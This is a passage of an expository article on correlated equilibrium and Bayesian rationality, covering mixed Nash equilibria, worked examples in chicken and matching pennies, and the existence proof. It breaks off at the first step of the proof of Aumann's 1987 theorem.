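# Correlated equilibrium and Bayesian rationality: Aumann's theorem, and why mixed Nash equilibrium is harder to justify

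## Games, mixed strategies and the Bayesian view of probability

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do at once. Its most widely used idea is the equilibrium that John Nash defined around 1950, in which each person makes a choice and nobody could do better by changing only their own. Nash's definition does not explain why rational people should reach an equilibrium. Robert Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave an explanation for correlated equilibrium, a broader concept in which the players' choices may be statistically dependent. He derived it from the ordinary theory of how a single person decides under uncertainty. The same derivation is not enough to justify Nash equilibrium, above all when players choose at random. The argument draws on game theory and the Bayesian theory of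 probability, which developed largely separately, and on a disagreement between them.

### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game in strategic form consists of a finite set of players and, for each player, a finite set of actions and a payoff function. The payoff function assigns a number to every action profile, which is a choice of one action for each player. Each player chooses once, and all choose simultaneously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), this means that no player learns the others' choices before making their own, even if they move at different times.

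An action is a best reply to the others' actions if no other action would give the player a higher payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions. Let uᵢ(a) be player i's payoff at the profile a, and let uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be his payoff if he alone switches to the action bᵢ. Then a is a Nash equilibrium when uᵢ(a) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action bᵢ.

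Sometimes a player's best reply doesn't depend on what the others do. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 2 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (6 against 2, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Other games have several equilibria. If Ann and Bob each pick one of two meeting places, and each gets 1 if they pick the same place and 0 otherwise, then meeting at either place is an equilibrium.

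Matching pennies has no equilibrium in definite actions. Ann and Bob each lay down a coin at the same time. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they differ. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell the loser would have done better by turning the coin over, so the game has an equilibrium only if the players can use mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions, such as heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4. The traditional picture is of a player who lets a coin or a roulette wheel decide. The players randomise independently and compare strategies by expected payoff, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

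Suppose Bob shows heads with probability q. Ann's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above 1/2, her only best reply is to show heads for certain. But Bob's best reply to that is to show tails for certain, which would make q zero, so no equilibrium has q above 1/2. Similar reasoning rules out q below 1/2. So q must be 1/2, and the same calculation for Bob shows that Ann must also show heads with probability 1/2. Each then expects a payoff of 0.

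At this equilibrium Ann gets 0 from heads, 0 from tails and 0 from any mixture of the two. She therefore has no reason of her own to randomise, and the even mixture is just one of her infinitely many best replies. Bob's payoffs determine her equilibrium mixture, since it has to leave him indifferent between heads and tails. If Ann's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 3 and Bob's payoffs stay the same, her equilibrium mixture stays at one half, while Bob's probability of heads drops to one third. This is odd, but game theorists can hardly do without mixed strategies, because Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use them, and matching pennies has none if they may not.

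There is an older argument for the even mixture that doesn't rely on equilibrium. John von Neumann, who developed the theory of two-person games of pure conflict in 1928, advised each player to make the worst case as good as possible. The even mixture guarantees Ann an average of 0 whatever Bob does, while any other mixture exposes her to an average loss. The historian of economics Nicola Giocoli points out in *Postwar game and decision theory* that this reasoning doesn't require assigning probabilities to what the other player will do. This makes it attractive, but outside games of pure conflict, playing safe and playing an equilibrium can require different strategies.

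### Savage: a probability for everything uncertain

The Bayesian approach starts instead with a single person's opinions. Its standard source is Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As Giocoli recounts, Savage wrote it to teach statisticians how they ought to decide, not to describe economic life.

Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, gives a plain account of the theory. There is a set of states of the world, exactly one of which is the true one. An event is any set of states. An act is a list that attaches a consequence to every state, as a bet on a horse attaches a gain to the states in which the horse wins and a loss to the rest. A person has preferences among acts, and Savage imposes axioms of consistency on them. Two of these are completeness (the person can rank any two acts, if only as equally good) and transitivity (if he prefers f to g and g to h, he prefers f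 to h). Savage then proves that anyone who obeys the full set of axioms chooses as if he had a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and always took the act with the highest expected utility. For an act f the quantity is

EU(f) = Σ p(ω) · u(f(ω)), summed over all states ω,

where p(ω) is the person's probability for the state ω and u(f(ω)) is the utility of what f gives him there. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

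Probability here measures one person's confidence. By Savage's definition, someone who would rather receive £100 if A happens than £100 if B happens thinks A is more probable. Savage allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence may assign different probabilities. His axioms require each person's beliefs and choices to be consistent, but do not determine what anyone should believe about horse races or the weather.

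Sugden doubts that reason demands even this much. He imagines Jane, who cannot say whether she prefers £10 for certain or a 1 in 1,024 chance of £15,000, which she wins if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row. She is equally unable to choose if the £10 is raised to £10.01. In Savage's theory both cases must count as indifference, and transitivity then implies that Jane is indifferent between £10 and £10.01, when she clearly prefers £10.01. Sugden finds no error in her reasoning. The objection seems fair, but it hardly favours classical game theory over Bayesian game theory, because players who rank mixed strategies by expected payoff also need complete and transitive preferences.

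### States, information and common knowledge

Each of several people may be unsure what the others know. Aumann models this in the standard way, which a pack of four cards can illustrate. Someone draws a card numbered 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/4, and lays it face down. Ann learns whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Both know what kind of hint the other gets.

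The four numbers are the states of the world. A number is enough to describe a state in the card example, but in a model of a game a state must specify everything any player is unsure of, including what each player does. A player's information partition divides the states into groups, where he cannot tell apart the states within a group. Ann's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and Bob's is {1, 2, 3}, {4}.

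Suppose the card is the 1. Ann conditions on her information by dropping the states she can exclude and scaling up the probabilities of the others until they sum to one. In general, P(E | G) = P(E and G) / P(G), where G is the group of states she cannot exclude. Her probability that the card is the 2 becomes (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2. Bob can exclude only the 4, so his becomes (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. They started from the same probabilities and now disagree because they learned different things.

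A player knows an event if it holds at every state in his group. If the card is the 1, both players know that it is not the 4, so this event is mutual knowledge. Ann also knows that Bob knows it, since she thinks the card is the 1 or the 2, and he would know it in either case. But Bob does not know that Ann knows it. He thinks the card could be the 3, and then Ann, having learned only that the number is high, would think the 4 possible. An event is common knowledge if all players know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. This event is not common knowledge, because the second condition fails.

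One can test for common knowledge without checking infinitely many levels of knowledge. The test starts with the true state, adds every state that some player cannot tell apart from it, and repeats this step for each added state until no new states appear. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains all the states collected. If the card is the 1, Ann's partition adds the 2, Bob's then adds the 3, and Ann's then adds the 4, so nothing is common knowledge beyond the fact that the card is one of the four. If a bystander then announces to both players that the card is not the 4, neither learns anything new about the card, but state 4 drops out of the model. The test now collects only {1, 2, 3}, so it becomes common knowledge that the card is not the 4. By the same test, whatever is true at every state of a model is common knowledge at every state, and Aumann uses this to express common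 knowledge of rationality.

The players must also know each other's partitions, and Aumann argues that this is not an extra assumption. If Bob were unsure whether Ann gets a hint, then "the card is the 1" would be an incomplete description of the world, and it should be split into two states, one where she gets the hint and one where she doesn't. After enough splitting, no doubt about the partitions can remain. He compares the list of states to a code book, which contains no real knowledge about the world. Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, agree that the definition of common knowledge requires a model known to all. But they warn that the arguments for such a model do not justify the further assumption that players have a prior, meaning probabilities over the whole set of states before anyone learns anything.

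### What to believe about an opponent

A Bayesian treats Ann's problem in matching pennies like any other decision under uncertainty. Ann should assign probabilities to Bob's actions and choose whatever gives her the highest expected payoff. Game theorists call a probability distribution over the other players' actions a conjecture. If Ann thinks that Bob will show heads with probability 0.6, showing heads gives her an expected payoff of 0.2 and mixing evenly gives her 0, so she should show heads. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classes the acts of other agents with "chance events, natural disasters and acts of God". Wolfgang Spohn, in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, attacked standard game theory from the same position, which he called orthodox Bayesian.

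A classical game theorist solves for the equilibrium without asking Ann for her conjecture. He finds that Bob shows heads with probability one half and treats her 0.6 as a mistake. Nau (2011) draws much the same contrast in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*: subjective probability theory permits any internally coherent beliefs, while in game theory the equilibrium conditions determine them, often uniquely. The split goes back to the founders of game theory. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, recall that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined probability "as frequency in the long run". That definition does not apply to a game that two people play only once.

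The disagreement became public in 1982, in the journal *Management Science*. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, held that a player should maximise expected utility given his own probabilities for the other players' moves, and that Bayesian theory has nothing to add. According to Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, they reasoned that no norm of Bayesian rationality prescribes how to form those probabilities, and that whether the others are rational, or think him rational, is an empirical question for each player. Ann may well have opinions on these questions, but in a single play they affect her choice only through her overall probability for Bob's move. If she gives even odds that Bob is a schemer who will certainly show tails or a careless player who shows heads four times in five, she can average the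 two cases to get a probability of 0.4 for heads, and show tails.

Kadane and Larkey concluded from this that the distinction between games of pure conflict and other games loses most of its importance, while the distinction between single and repeated play gains some. They wanted economists to turn to cognitive psychology to learn where players' beliefs come from. Levi notes that, on their view, perfectly rational players can finish a game without reaching a Nash equilibrium or any other solution that game theorists have proposed.

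John Harsanyi, who had brought Bayesian players into game theory in the 1960s, replied in the same journal with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He objected that Kadane and Larkey discard the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He saw game theory's task as finding out how to choose the subjective probabilities "in a rational manner" (quoted by Larrouy and Lecouteux). He thought the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect full rationality of one another.

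How much Ann learns from knowing that Bob is rational depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it means she cannot reasonably give any probability to his cooperating, so Kadane and Larkey concede too little when they leave her belief entirely to experience. In matching pennies, where Ann wants to match Bob's choice and Bob wants to avoid a match, it rules out neither heads nor tails. Bob will show heads if he expects tails from Ann. He may expect tails because he thinks that she expects tails from him, and she may expect that because she thinks that he expects heads from her. She would show heads if she expected heads from him, which brings the reasoning back to Bob's showing heads. Every step assumes that the person concerned chooses rationally, and similar reasoning supports Bob's showing tails. So Ann can be certain that Bob is rational, that he thinks her rational, and so on to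 any depth, and still put the probability of heads at 0.6. Harsanyi was right that an opponent's rationality constrains one's beliefs about him, but in this game it does not require those beliefs to match the equilibrium.

Aumann sided with Harsanyi on the main point. He wrote that Kadane and Larkey had ignored the fact that a rational player must consider how the other players reason about him. Larrouy and Lecouteux have since defended the appeal to psychology. They consider Aumann's assumptions too demanding for real people, and propose that people predict an opponent's decision by simulating it in their own minds.

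Aumann was also dissatisfied with the usual case for Nash equilibrium. In a two-person game, he observed, the first player has reason to play his part only if he believes that the second will play hers, which makes sense for her only if she believes that he will play his. He called this a circular argument, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". In the meeting-place game the argument supports either place equally well, so it gives Ann no reason to choose one over the other. In Aumann's view, the difficulty remains even when the equilibrium is unique, since each player's reason still depends on the other's. Mixed strategies are harder still to justify, because even a firm belief that Bob will mix evenly gives Ann no positive reason to mix evenly herself.

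Aumann granted that Nash equilibrium makes sense if for some reason each player knows which strategies the others are using, but he thought this a restrictive assumption. He started instead from the Bayesian objection. He assumed that every player assigns probabilities to everything, including the other players' choices, and that all these probabilities come from one shared prior. He also assumed it is common knowledge that each player maximises his expected payoff given what he knows. Under these assumptions, the resulting pattern of play is a correlated equilibrium, but not necessarily a Nash equilibrium.

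## Correlated equilibrium: definition, calculation and existence

Players who use mixed strategies randomize separately, so Ann's coin carries no information about Bob's. In 1974 Aumann considered what happens when the players' random devices are correlated. The simplest case is a public event. In the meeting-place game, Ann and Bob could watch one coin toss and both go to the first place on heads and the second on tails. They would always meet and get 1 each, whereas if they tossed separate coins they would meet only half the time. Neither would have a reason to deviate, because once the coin had landed each would expect the other to be at a particular place.

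Aumann's more surprising idea was that signals can also be related without being identical. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024), named after Aumann's 1974 article, retells one of his examples. A device selects A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. The first player, Ann, learns only whether it selected A, and the second, Bob, learns only whether it selected C. If Ann learns "A", she knows that Bob has learned "not C". If she learns "not A", B and C are equally likely, so she cannot tell which signal Bob has.

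The article was mainly about players who base their choices on events such as horse races and elections, and who may disagree about the probabilities of those events. The case in which everyone agrees on the probabilities was a by-product, but it became the best-known part. Robert Rosenthal named it "correlated equilibrium" in the same year.

### Private recommendations

Aumann defined the concept more simply in 1987. Suppose a mediator draws an action profile from a joint distribution p that all the players know. The mediator then privately tells each player only his own action in the profile. Players don't have to obey. The distribution p is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey.

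To turn this into a formula, suppose player i hears the recommendation aᵢ. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of the others and p(aᵢ) for the total probability that the mediator recommends aᵢ to him. By the rule for conditioning, he now gives the others' actions the probability

p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) = p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) / p(aᵢ).

His expected payoff from obeying is the sum of p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over all a₋ᵢ. If he plays another action bᵢ instead, his payoffs change but his information stays the same, so his expected payoff is the sum of p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) · uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ). Obeying must be at least as good. Multiplying both sides by p(aᵢ), which is positive, gives

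Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, summed over all a₋ᵢ.

A correlated equilibrium is a distribution that satisfies this inequality for every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every deviation bᵢ. If the mediator never recommends aᵢ, every term is zero and the inequality holds trivially. Economists call these inequalities incentive constraints.

The conditions for correlated equilibrium rule out an arrangement in the prisoner's dilemma where Ann and Bob toss a coin to decide which of them defects while the other cooperates. The defector gets 6 and the cooperator 0, so each would average 3, which is more than the 2 they get from cooperating with each other. But defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, so when the recommendation is to cooperate, the difference in square brackets is negative in every term. A mediator can change only what a player believes about the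 others, and defecting is better whatever the player believes.

### The game of chicken

Correlation achieves more in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or dare. These are Aumann's payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Bob: yield | Bob: dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann: dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver prefers to dare if the other yields (7 against 6) and to yield if the other dares (2 against 0). So there are two Nash equilibria in definite actions. In one, Ann yields and Bob dares, with payoffs (2, 7), and in the other they swap roles, with payoffs (7, 2).

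The third Nash equilibrium is mixed. If Bob yields with probability q, Ann expects 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q from yielding and 7q from daring. She is indifferent when 2 + 4q = 7q, which gives q = 2/3. By symmetry, Ann also yields with probability 2/3. Each driver's expected payoff is then 7 × 2/3 = 4⅔. Since they randomise independently, they crash with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

Suppose a mediator chooses among three cells with probability 1/3 each: both yield, only Ann yields, only Bob yields. If Ann hears "dare", she knows that Bob has heard "yield", because the mediator never picks the crash. Daring gives her 7 and yielding gives her 6, so she dares. If she hears "yield", Bob is equally likely to have heard either word. Yielding gives her (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring gives her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so she yields. The same holds for Bob, so the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Each driver's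 expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

No lottery over the Nash equilibria can match the total payoff of 10 that the drivers expect with the mediator. Their payoffs add up to 9 in each pure equilibrium and 9⅓ in the mixed one. A public coin toss to decide who yields would give each driver 4½ on average. The mediator does better because the signals are private. If both drivers knew that both had been told to yield, each would dare. A driver who knows only their own instruction to yield obeys it because the other may have been told to dare.

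Aumann's device with A, B and C produces this distribution if Ann dares on "A" and yields otherwise, and Bob dares on "C" and yields otherwise. In 1974 he applied it to a larger game, chicken with a third action for each player. Forges and Ray give the Nash equilibrium payoffs of that game as 4, 14/3 and 56/23 for each player, so both players do better with the device, which gives them 5 each. In chicken itself the comparison is less clear-cut, because a driver who dares in a pure equilibrium gets 7 and would prefer that to 5.

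In the laboratory experiments that Forges and Ray review, the vast majority of subjects followed a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to tell which of several possible reasons led them to do so.

### The best symmetric equilibrium

The equal-thirds distribution is not the best that a mediator can do. Let a be the probability that both drivers yield, b the probability of each of the two cells in which only one yields, and c the probability of a crash. Each driver's expected payoff is 6a + 2b + 7b + 0c = 6a + 9b. The incentive constraints reduce to two inequalities:

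- On hearing "yield", obeying is worthwhile if 6a + 2b ≥ 7a + 0b, which means 2b ≥ a.
- On hearing "dare", obeying is worthwhile if 7b + 0c ≥ 6b + 2c, which means b ≥ 2c.

The task is to maximise 6a + 9b subject to these two inequalities, a + 2b + c = 1, and a, b, c ≥ 0. This is a linear programme because the objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities. Crashes have a payoff of zero, which suggests c = 0. Then a = 1 − 2b and the payoff is 6 − 3b, so b should be as small as possible. The first constraint becomes 2b ≥ 1 − 2b, so b is at least 1/4. The solution is a = 1/2, b = 1/4 and c = 0, which gives each player an expected payoff of 5.25.

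To confirm that a positive c cannot help, one can use a + 2b + c = 1 to rewrite the payoff as

6a + 9b = 5.25 + 0.75(a − 2b) − 5.25c.

The second term is never positive, because a ≤ 2b, and the third is never positive either, so the maximum is 5.25. Asymmetric distributions cannot raise the total above 10.5, because the mediator could turn any correlated equilibrium of chicken into a symmetric one with the same total by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to swap the drivers' roles.

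The constraint 2b ≥ a holds with equality at the solution. A driver who hears "yield" expects 4⅔ whether he yields or dares, so any increase in the probability of both yielding would make daring the better choice.

One might hope to escape this limit by asking the players to commit to obedience before they hear anything. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced this weaker concept in 1978, and game theorists now call it coarse correlated equilibrium. As Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, explains, a player then compares obedience only with fixed alternatives such as always daring. In chicken this changes nothing, since always daring differs from obedience only when the recommendation is to yield. With three actions it can matter. Forges and Ray use this example:

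| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

If both players commit to following a mediator who picks each diagonal cell with probability 1/3, each gets 4 on average. The row player does better to commit, because refusing gives her at most 8/3, from always playing top. But if she can wait for her recommendation before deciding, and it is "bottom", she knows that the column player is playing right, and she switches to top to get 4 instead of 2. The only correlated equilibrium of this game is (top, left), which gives each player 3. Correlated equilibrium is a stricter test than commitment in advance because players can act on everything their recommendations reveal.

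### The set of correlated equilibria

A player with m actions has m(m − 1) incentive constraints, one for each recommendation and each alternative to it. A finite game therefore has finitely many constraints, all linear in the probabilities. Together with the requirements that the probabilities sum to 1 and are not negative, they make the set of correlated equilibria a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions. Any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, because it satisfies the same linear constraints.

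Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a point of this polytope. Suppose each player i plays aᵢ with probability xᵢ(aᵢ), independently of the others. The joint distribution is then the product p(a) = x₁(a₁) · x₂(a₂) · … · xₙ(aₙ). In the incentive constraint for a recommendation aᵢ, the factor xᵢ(aᵢ) appears in every term. If it is positive, dividing by it leaves the condition that aᵢ is at least as good as bᵢ against the others' mixed strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, this condition holds for every action that a player uses with positive probability. Conversely, if a correlated equilibrium is a product distribution, the players' mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because a player then learns nothing about the others' actions from a recommendation.

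The Nash equilibria of a game do not in general form a convex set. In chicken, averaging the two pure equilibria gives the public-coin distribution, which is not a product distribution because the drivers always choose opposite actions. This is one reason Nash equilibria are harder to compute than correlated equilibria. Linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium, including the best one by any linear criterion.

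In generic two-by-two games (roughly, those without exact coincidences among the payoffs), the polytope is either a single point or a three-dimensional bipyramid, which is two pyramids joined at a triangular base. Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026) recover this earlier result in *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games*. Chicken's polytope is a bipyramid. Its five corners are the three Nash equilibria, the distribution that gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25, and one with probability 2/5 on each of the cells where only one driver yields and 1/5 on the crash. This last corner gives each driver only 3.6, so correlation can also leave both drivers worse off than independent mixing does.

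Matching pennies has only one correlated equilibrium, as its incentive constraints show. Let HT be the probability that the mediator tells Ann "heads" and Bob "tails", and so on for the other cells. Ann wants to match, so her constraints are HH ≥ HT and TT ≥ TH. Bob wants to differ, so his are TH ≥ HH and HT ≥ TT. Together, these give HH ≥ HT ≥ TT ≥ TH ≥ HH, so all four probabilities must equal 1/4, which is the mixed Nash equilibrium. A mediator cannot help because any information about the opponent's coin that helps one player hurts the other.

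### Existence without Nash's theorem

Every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, because Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. But Nash's proof relies on a fixed-point theorem for continuous functions, a more advanced tool than should be needed for a set defined by linear inequalities. Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989) gave an elementary proof based on linear duality. Von Stengel's *Correlated Equilibria* presents this proof as an auxiliary zero-sum game between two new players, a mediator and a challenger.

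The mediator chooses an action profile s of the original game. The challenger chooses a player i, an action a of that player and an alternative b. If player i plays a in s, the challenger pays the mediator what i would lose by switching to b, namely uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ). If this amount is negative, the mediator pays the challenger its absolute value. If i plays any other action in s, neither pays.

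A mixed strategy for the mediator is a probability distribution over action profiles. Its expected payoff against the challenge (i, a, b) is the left-hand side of the incentive constraint for player i, recommendation a and deviation b. So a correlated equilibrium is precisely a mixed strategy whose expected payoff is at least 0 against every challenge, and the proof has to show that one exists.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest expected payoff that a player can guarantee with a single mixed strategy in a finite two-person zero-sum game equals the lowest to which the opponent can hold him with a single mixed strategy. So it is enough to show that the mediator can get at least 0 when he already knows the challenger's mixed strategy, which is much easier.

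Let y(a, b) be the probability with which the challenger picks player i and the switch from a to b. The mediator replies with a product distribution, in which player i plays a with probability x(a). For fixed actions s₋ᵢ of the others, the part of the mediator's expected payoff that concerns player i is the sum of x(a) · y(a, b) · [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)] over all a and b. Collecting the terms that contain the same payoff turns this into

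Σ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) · [x(a) · Σ y(a, b) − Σ x(c) · y(c, a)],

where the outer sum runs over a, the first inner sum over b and the second over c. The first product in the square brackets is the probability that the challenger's switches move away from a, and the second sum is the probability that they move to a. If the two are equal for every action, the whole expression is zero, whatever the payoffs are and whatever the others do.

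Suppose, for instance, that the challenger puts probability 0.3 on moving Ann from yield to dare and 0.1 on moving her from dare to yield. The mediator then has Ann yield with probability 1/4 and dare with probability 3/4. The switches move a probability of 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075 from yield to dare and 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075 from dare to yield, so Ann's distribution is unchanged and the challenger gains nothing from her.

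Such a balancing distribution always exists because the challenger's switches define a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from one action to another with fixed probabilities. Every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution, one that its own moves leave unchanged. Nau and McCardle, who found a similar proof independently, describe in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (1990) how a player could reach a stationary distribution. The player starts from any distribution, shifts probability between actions as the challenger proposes, and repeats the same shifts until inflow and outflow balance. A stationary distribution is itself a fixed point, as they point out, but only of a linear map, and proving that it exists is much easier than proving Nash's theorem.

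The mediator can thus secure 0 against any mixed strategy of the challenger that he knows. By the minimax theorem, he has one mixed strategy that secures at least 0 against all of them, and this is a correlated equilibrium. ∎

The last step is also why the argument does not produce a Nash equilibrium. Each reply in the proof is a product distribution, but different challenger strategies may require different replies. The single strategy that the minimax theorem gives may be a mixture of these replies, and a mixture of product distributions is usually not a product distribution. A product distribution that worked against every challenger strategy would be a Nash equilibrium, but the proof does not show that one exists.

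The Markov chain is needed only because players may disobey after hearing their recommendations. *Computation of exact equilibria* (Farina, 2024) gives a shorter version for coarse correlated equilibrium, where the challenger proposes a fixed action for a player regardless of the recommendation. The mediator can then have each player draw an action with probabilities proportional to those the challenger uses for that player's deviations. Hart and Schmeidler also extended their result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

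### Rich signals and bare recommendations

Aumann's 1974 version uses a random device, and each player has an information partition of the device's possible outcomes. After receiving his information, a player chooses any action he likes, with no mediator recommending one. Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, describes a correlated equilibrium in this sense as a Nash equilibrium of the original game extended by an initial signalling phase.

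Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, write out such an extended game for chicken with slightly different payoffs and a three-outcome device like Aumann's. Each driver receives one of two signals and chooses one of two actions, so each has four strategies and there are sixteen pairs. Three of the pairs are equilibria in definite strategies. In two, the drivers ignore their signals and play one of the original game's definite equilibria. In the third, they use the signals and do better on average than in the mixed equilibrium. Since all three equilibria are possible with the same device, a device does not determine how the players will use it.

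In the 1974 version, a player may learn much more than a recommended action. For example, he might receive any one of ten signals and yield on seven of them. The two definitions still allow the same distributions over action profiles.

One direction is immediate, because a mediator who only recommends an action to each player is a special case of a device. The device's outcomes are action profiles, and each player's partition groups together the profiles that contain the same action for that player.

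For the other direction, suppose that Ann yields on several signals in an equilibrium with rich signals. At each of these signals, yielding gives her at least as much as daring. If she is told only "yield" instead, her expected advantage from yielding is the average of her advantages at the separate signals, weighted by the probability of each signal given that she yields. None of these advantages is negative, so their average isn't either, and she still has no reason to dare. The same argument applies to every player and every action, so the original distribution over action profiles is a correlated equilibrium in the 1987 sense. Coarser information cannot create a profitable deviation, because any rule Ann could follow after hearing only "yield" was already available to her when she knew more. Aumann uses the same averaging step to prove his theorem about rational players.

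The result does not appear in the 1974 article. According to Forges and Ray, Moulin and Vial referred to it in 1978 as known and easy to check, and Aumann said that a conversation with the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had made it clear to him. He stressed that the definitions agree only if the device and the partitions are free to vary. With one fixed set of partitions, the definitions can differ because the players may lack the signals that some distributions require.

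The equivalence covers how often each action profile occurs, but not what the players believe when they choose. Suppose a public coin decides how Ann and Bob play chicken. On heads they follow the equal-thirds mediator, and on tails Ann yields and Bob dares. When Ann is told to yield, she believes Bob will yield with probability 1/2 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. If she hears only "yield" and never sees the coin, that probability is 1/5. Bach and Perea (2020), in *Two definitions of correlated equilibrium*, show that the two versions can differ in both beliefs and choices once the players have received their information. Common belief in rationality and a common prior are enough to characterise the 1974 version. The version with bare recommendations also needs a condition they call "one-theory-per-choice", which excludes players like Ann, who may choose the same action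 under two different beliefs.

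## Aumann's theorem: from rational players to correlated equilibrium

In the definitions so far, the players' actions are correlated because a mediator or random device sends them related signals. Aumann's 1987 theorem needs no such device. It concerns people who have some information, from any source, and act in their own interest given what they know. As Forges and Ray point out, this gives correlated equilibrium a foundation that doesn't depend on Nash equilibrium. Aumann's 1974 version defined it as a Nash equilibrium of a game enlarged by signals, so anyone who doubted that rational people play Nash equilibria had the same reason to doubt correlated equilibrium.

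### The model

Besides an ordinary finite game, the model has four ingredients:

- a finite set of states of the world
- a prior p, which is one probability distribution over the states that all players share
- an information partition for each player
- a function sᵢ for each player i, where sᵢ(ω) is his action at the state ω

The function sᵢ must have the same value at any two states that player i cannot tell apart, which means that he knows which action he is taking. A player who could commit to a mixed strategy before seeing which action it produced would seem to break this rule. Aumann replies that the commitment can be counted as an additional action, and that this leaves the set of possible outcomes unchanged. The state includes a player's own action in order to represent the other players' uncertainty about it, though some critics object to including it.

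Let G be the group of states that player i cannot exclude at ω. He is Bayes rational at ω if no other action would give him a higher expected payoff given G. For every alternative bᵢ this requires

Σ p(ω′ | G) · [uᵢ(sᵢ(ω′), s₋ᵢ(ω′)) − uᵢ(bᵢ, s₋ᵢ(ω′))] ≥ 0, summed over all states ω′ in G.

The model takes the players' information as given. Aumann grants that players may get some of it by reasoning about each other, such as the knowledge that nobody will choose a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do). He does not think the theorem depends on separating this from outside information.

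### Chicken with three states

The following model describes Ann and Bob playing chicken. It uses the same letters as Aumann's 1974 device, but a state now describes the whole situation, including what each driver does.

| State | Prior | Ann | Bob | Ann cannot exclude | Bob cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | dares | yields | A | A, B |
| B | 1/3 | yields | yields | B, C | A, B |
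| C | 1/3 | yields | dares | B, C | C |

The expected payoffs are the same as with the mediator. At state A, Ann knows that Bob is yielding, so she dares. Bob thinks A and B are equally likely, so he thinks Ann is as likely to dare as to yield. He yields because he expects a payoff of 4 from yielding and 3.5 from daring. At state C their roles are reversed. At state B each driver thinks the other is as likely to dare as to yield, so both yield. Each driver is therefore Bayes rational at every state.

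Neither driver randomises in this model, since at every state each has a single best action and takes it. The prior probability that Ann yields is 2/3, the same as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Here, though, 2/3 is the probability that someone without her information should assign to her yielding, and Ann herself knows what she will do. Her action is also correlated with Bob's in the three-state model, so the drivers never crash, whereas in the mixed equilibrium their actions are independent and they sometimes do.

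### The theorem and its proof

For each action profile a, let π(a) be the total prior probability of the states at which the players play a. By Aumann's theorem, if every player is Bayes rational at every state, then π is a correlated equilibrium.

To prove the theorem, we assume for simplicity that every state has positive probability. We then derive the incentive constraint for an arbitrary player i, action aᵢ and deviation bᵢ.

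1. Take any group G in player i's partition at which he plays aᵢ. Since he is rational there, Σ p(ω | G) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(ω)) − uᵢ(bᵢ, s₋ᵢ(ω))] ≥ 0, summed over the states in G.
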